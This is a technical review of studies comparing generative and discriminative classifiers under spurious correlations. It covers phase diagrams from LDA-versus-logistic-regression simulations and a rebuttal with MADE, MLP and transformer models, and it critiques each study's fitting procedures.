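To see when each method does better, Li and colleagues fixed the training set at 32 examples and the number of features at 1,024, then varied B and the noise variance together. Each point in the plot is one simulated dataset, coloured by which method had the higher average (in-distribution) accuracy and which had the higher accuracy out of distribution. They drew several such plots for increasing σ and call them generalisation phase diagrams, by analogy with charts of when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

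| Phase | Better in distribution | Better out of distribution | Where it occurs | Benchmarks that Li and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generative | Generative | Strong noise | Waterbirds, FMoW |
| 2 | Discriminative | Discriminative | Weak noise | None |
| 3 | Discriminative | Generative | Moderate noise and a suitable B | CelebA, CivilComments |
| 4 | Generative | Discriminative | Very rare | None |

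They put Camelyon17 on the border between phases 1 and 3.

The noise variance determines how easily logistic regression can memorise the training data. When the noise features are strong, they give it distinctive patterns to fit, so it overfits and does worse than the generative classifier on both average and minority accuracy. When they are weak, they can hardly widen the margin, so logistic regression has to rely on real evidence and does better on both. At intermediate variance, it overfits somewhat, but a strong shortcut keeps its average accuracy high while its minority accuracy suffers. This is phase 3, and it has the same pattern as the CelebA results that Li and colleagues describe as effective robustness.

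As σ grows, the generative classifier relies more on the spurious and noise features. Li and colleagues say that neither method is better everywhere, but that generative classifiers should do relatively better as B or the noise variance increases, and neither has an upper limit. This argument is reasonable for these two methods, since B cancels out of LDA's large-sample rule, while a larger B lets a maximum-margin classifier get the same margin from the shortcut with less weight. It does not show how often real datasets have such strong shortcuts or noise.

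Li and colleagues acknowledge that B and the noise variance are hard to map onto a real image or text dataset, and they assign each benchmark to a phase according to which classifier won. This method puts every dataset in one of the four phases or on a border, so the placement cannot be wrong and cannot predict the outcome on a new dataset.

A dataset's phase also changes with the experimental protocol, including which models are trained, although the diagrams suggest that it is a property of the dataset. In the Amazon team's CivilComments results, the generative model loses to BERT on both measures, which is phase 2. In the Camelyon17 tests of Sudakov and colleagues, the larger diffusion classifier did better than ERM in distribution and slightly worse at the new hospital. Taken literally, this is phase 4, but the 1.3-point gap is well within the noise on that dataset.

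CelebA and CivilComments each have one rare class, so equal priors alone could put a generative classifier in phase 3 on these benchmarks, even if it has learned nothing different. The simulation has equal classes, so equal priors cannot produce phase 3 there. A benchmark result that matches the diagram may therefore have a different cause.

### The same data with neural networks

*Generative vs Discriminative* repeats the experiment with small neural networks and rejects the conclusion. The data come from nearly the same formulas, with equally sized classes and a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The main change is that the spurious feature, which was exactly B or −B, now comes from a bell curve around one of two centres, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues (2020).

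The discriminative model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, with 17,410 parameters. The generative model, with 18,440 parameters, is a masked autoencoder for distribution estimation (MADE), which Germain, Gregor and colleagues introduced in *MADE* (2015). It predicts each feature from the ones before it, as a language model predicts each word, but a mask on its connections lets it make all these predictions in a single pass. Here it also receives the class, and it outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each feature.

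Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units in the main configuration, and the team trained them with the same optimiser and learning rate. They repeated the comparison with other widths and depths, between 2 and 64 noise features, five distances between the core feature's class means and five seeds. The results all go against the generative model:

- The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that follows the core feature. MADE's boundary was curved and favoured the majority examples, and it failed completely when the team removed the spurious feature at test time.
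- As the number of noise features grew, MADE fell to near-chance accuracy, while the MLP lost little.
- The MLP had higher average and worst-group accuracy at every size of training set, and more data did not fully cure MADE's reliance on the shortcut.
- When the team made the core feature more informative relative to the shortcut, the MLP improved and MADE hardly changed.

They then replaced both networks with transformers built on a shared backbone that treats each feature as a token. The discriminative transformer sees all features at once, while the generative one reads them in order and outputs a Gaussian distribution for each. The discriminative model again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

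The classes are equally common, so the threshold effects that complicate CivilComments do not arise here. The team's explanation is that a generative classifier has to capture every regularity in the inputs, including the shortcut, so it assigns a low likelihood to examples that break the shortcut and misclassifies them.

The last step does not follow as stated. A generative classifier compares the likelihoods under each class, so its accuracy depends on whether it gets their ratio right. It can correctly classify an unusual example that is very improbable under its true class if the example is even less probable under the other.

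### Whether LDA had an unfair advantage

Li and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression, but the Amazon team deliberately avoided this pair. The team argues that LDA has a closed-form solution and an inherent advantage when the data match its Gaussian assumptions exactly, while logistic regression learns iteratively and can end up with a poor boundary when there are many features and few examples. Comparing the two would then mix the effect of the objective with the effect of the fitting procedure.

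The premise is only partly true of Li and colleagues' data. The core and noise features are Gaussian, and LDA's assumption of a shared covariance matrix is correct. But the spurious feature, which decides the result, is far from Gaussian. Sanghavi warns that LDA may suffer in such cases, and by the calculation above the loss is 21 points of minority accuracy with σ = 0.6. The comparison put LDA at a disadvantage in this respect.

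The objection about fitting procedures is stronger. In these small samples, infinitely many logistic regression solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the result depends on which one training reaches. Li and colleagues did not regularise the logistic regression, although they tuned weight decay for the ResNets on the real benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that stronger regularisation lowers worst-group error in overparameterised models but raises average error somewhat. A tuned logistic regression might have narrowed the gap. The simulation is best read as showing that a particular generative method beat an untuned discriminative one on data with a very clean core feature.

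### Whether MADE fitted the data

The Amazon team's pair has the opposite weakness, because its MADE outputs a single Gaussian for each feature and the spurious feature has two peaks within each class. *Fast likelihood-free cosmology with neural density estimators and active learning* (2019) lists this restriction as one of two key limitations of a single MADE, along with sensitivity to feature order. In a two-feature example from *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017), a Gaussian MADE represents the distribution perfectly when it reads the features in one order and cannot learn it in the other.

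The order of the features doesn't matter in the Amazon team's data, because they are independent within a class, but the two peaks are a problem in any order. If the peaks are at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure, since the team does not give one), the best single bell curve makes a spurious value of 1 worth 3.6 points of log-odds, when the true value is 2.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the peaks merge and the error nearly disappears, with a fitted value of 1.2 points and a true value of 1.4. The misfit would persist with unlimited data, which could explain why more training examples did not fix MADE's reliance on the shortcut. The transformer is not an independent check, because it uses the same bell-curve outputs and so has the same fault.

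Misfit cannot explain everything, however, because the best possible Gaussian MADE on these data is easy to work out. Within a class the features are independent, so each bell curve should have a constant mean and spread. That is LDA's model, and it gives a straight boundary. It would behave very differently from the network that the team trained:

- It would put zero weight on noise features. Finite samples blur this, but not much. By a standard approximation for LDA, a core-only accuracy of 95.2% would drop to about 94.4% with 64 noise features, one useless spurious feature and 1,000 training examples. MADE dropped to near chance.
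- It would give a more reliable core feature more weight, in proportion to 1/σ². MADE barely responded.
- If the team removed the spurious feature by setting it to zero, the model would classify by the core feature alone and do well. MADE failed completely.

MADE's training therefore seems to have ended well short of its best fit, plausibly because of early stopping. The team halted training after 50 epochs (passes through the data) without an improvement in validation accuracy. That rule suits the MLP, whose loss is closely tied to accuracy, but a density model's accuracy can stay flat for a long time while the model is still learning the data distribution. With a batch size of 256 and, say, 1,000 training examples, 50 epochs are only 200 updates, at a small learning rate of 0.0001. Stopping on held-out likelihood would have suited MADE better.

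Papamakarios and colleagues give a simple test for such failures, which subtracts the model's predicted mean from each feature, divides by the predicted standard deviation, and checks whether the results look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In Li and colleagues' model with B = 1, even the best Gaussian fit would fail this test on the spurious feature, because the result would be +0.33 for every majority example of class +1 and −3 for every minority example of that class. The Amazon team reports neither this test nor any held-out likelihood.

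MADE is unlikely to have lost to the MLP because it was too small. With 64 noise features, the MLP won with 25,346 parameters to MADE's 42,372. MADE's count includes connections that its mask switches off, so its effective size is smaller, but it needs only a constant mean and spread for each feature.

The near-chance results may still matter in practice. The team trained an ordinary density network with ordinary settings, and it learned worse than a classifier of similar size. A developer who adopts a generative classifier takes on the harder fitting problem and has to notice when the fit is poor. That problem is separate from whether the generative objective itself favours shortcuts.

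More flexible density models could separate the two. *SECRET* (2025), a simulator for cosmic-ray electrons, replaces each MADE output with the parameters of a mixture of distributions, which can have several peaks. Papamakarios and colleagues instead stack MADEs, and a stack of five learned two-peaked conditionals that a single MADE could not. A mixture with two components would match the Amazon team's spurious feature exactly. If trained to the best held-out likelihood, it should approach the same Bayes rule as a well-trained MLP as the data grow. Any gap between the two models at small sample sizes would then come from the objective. Neither team ran that comparison.
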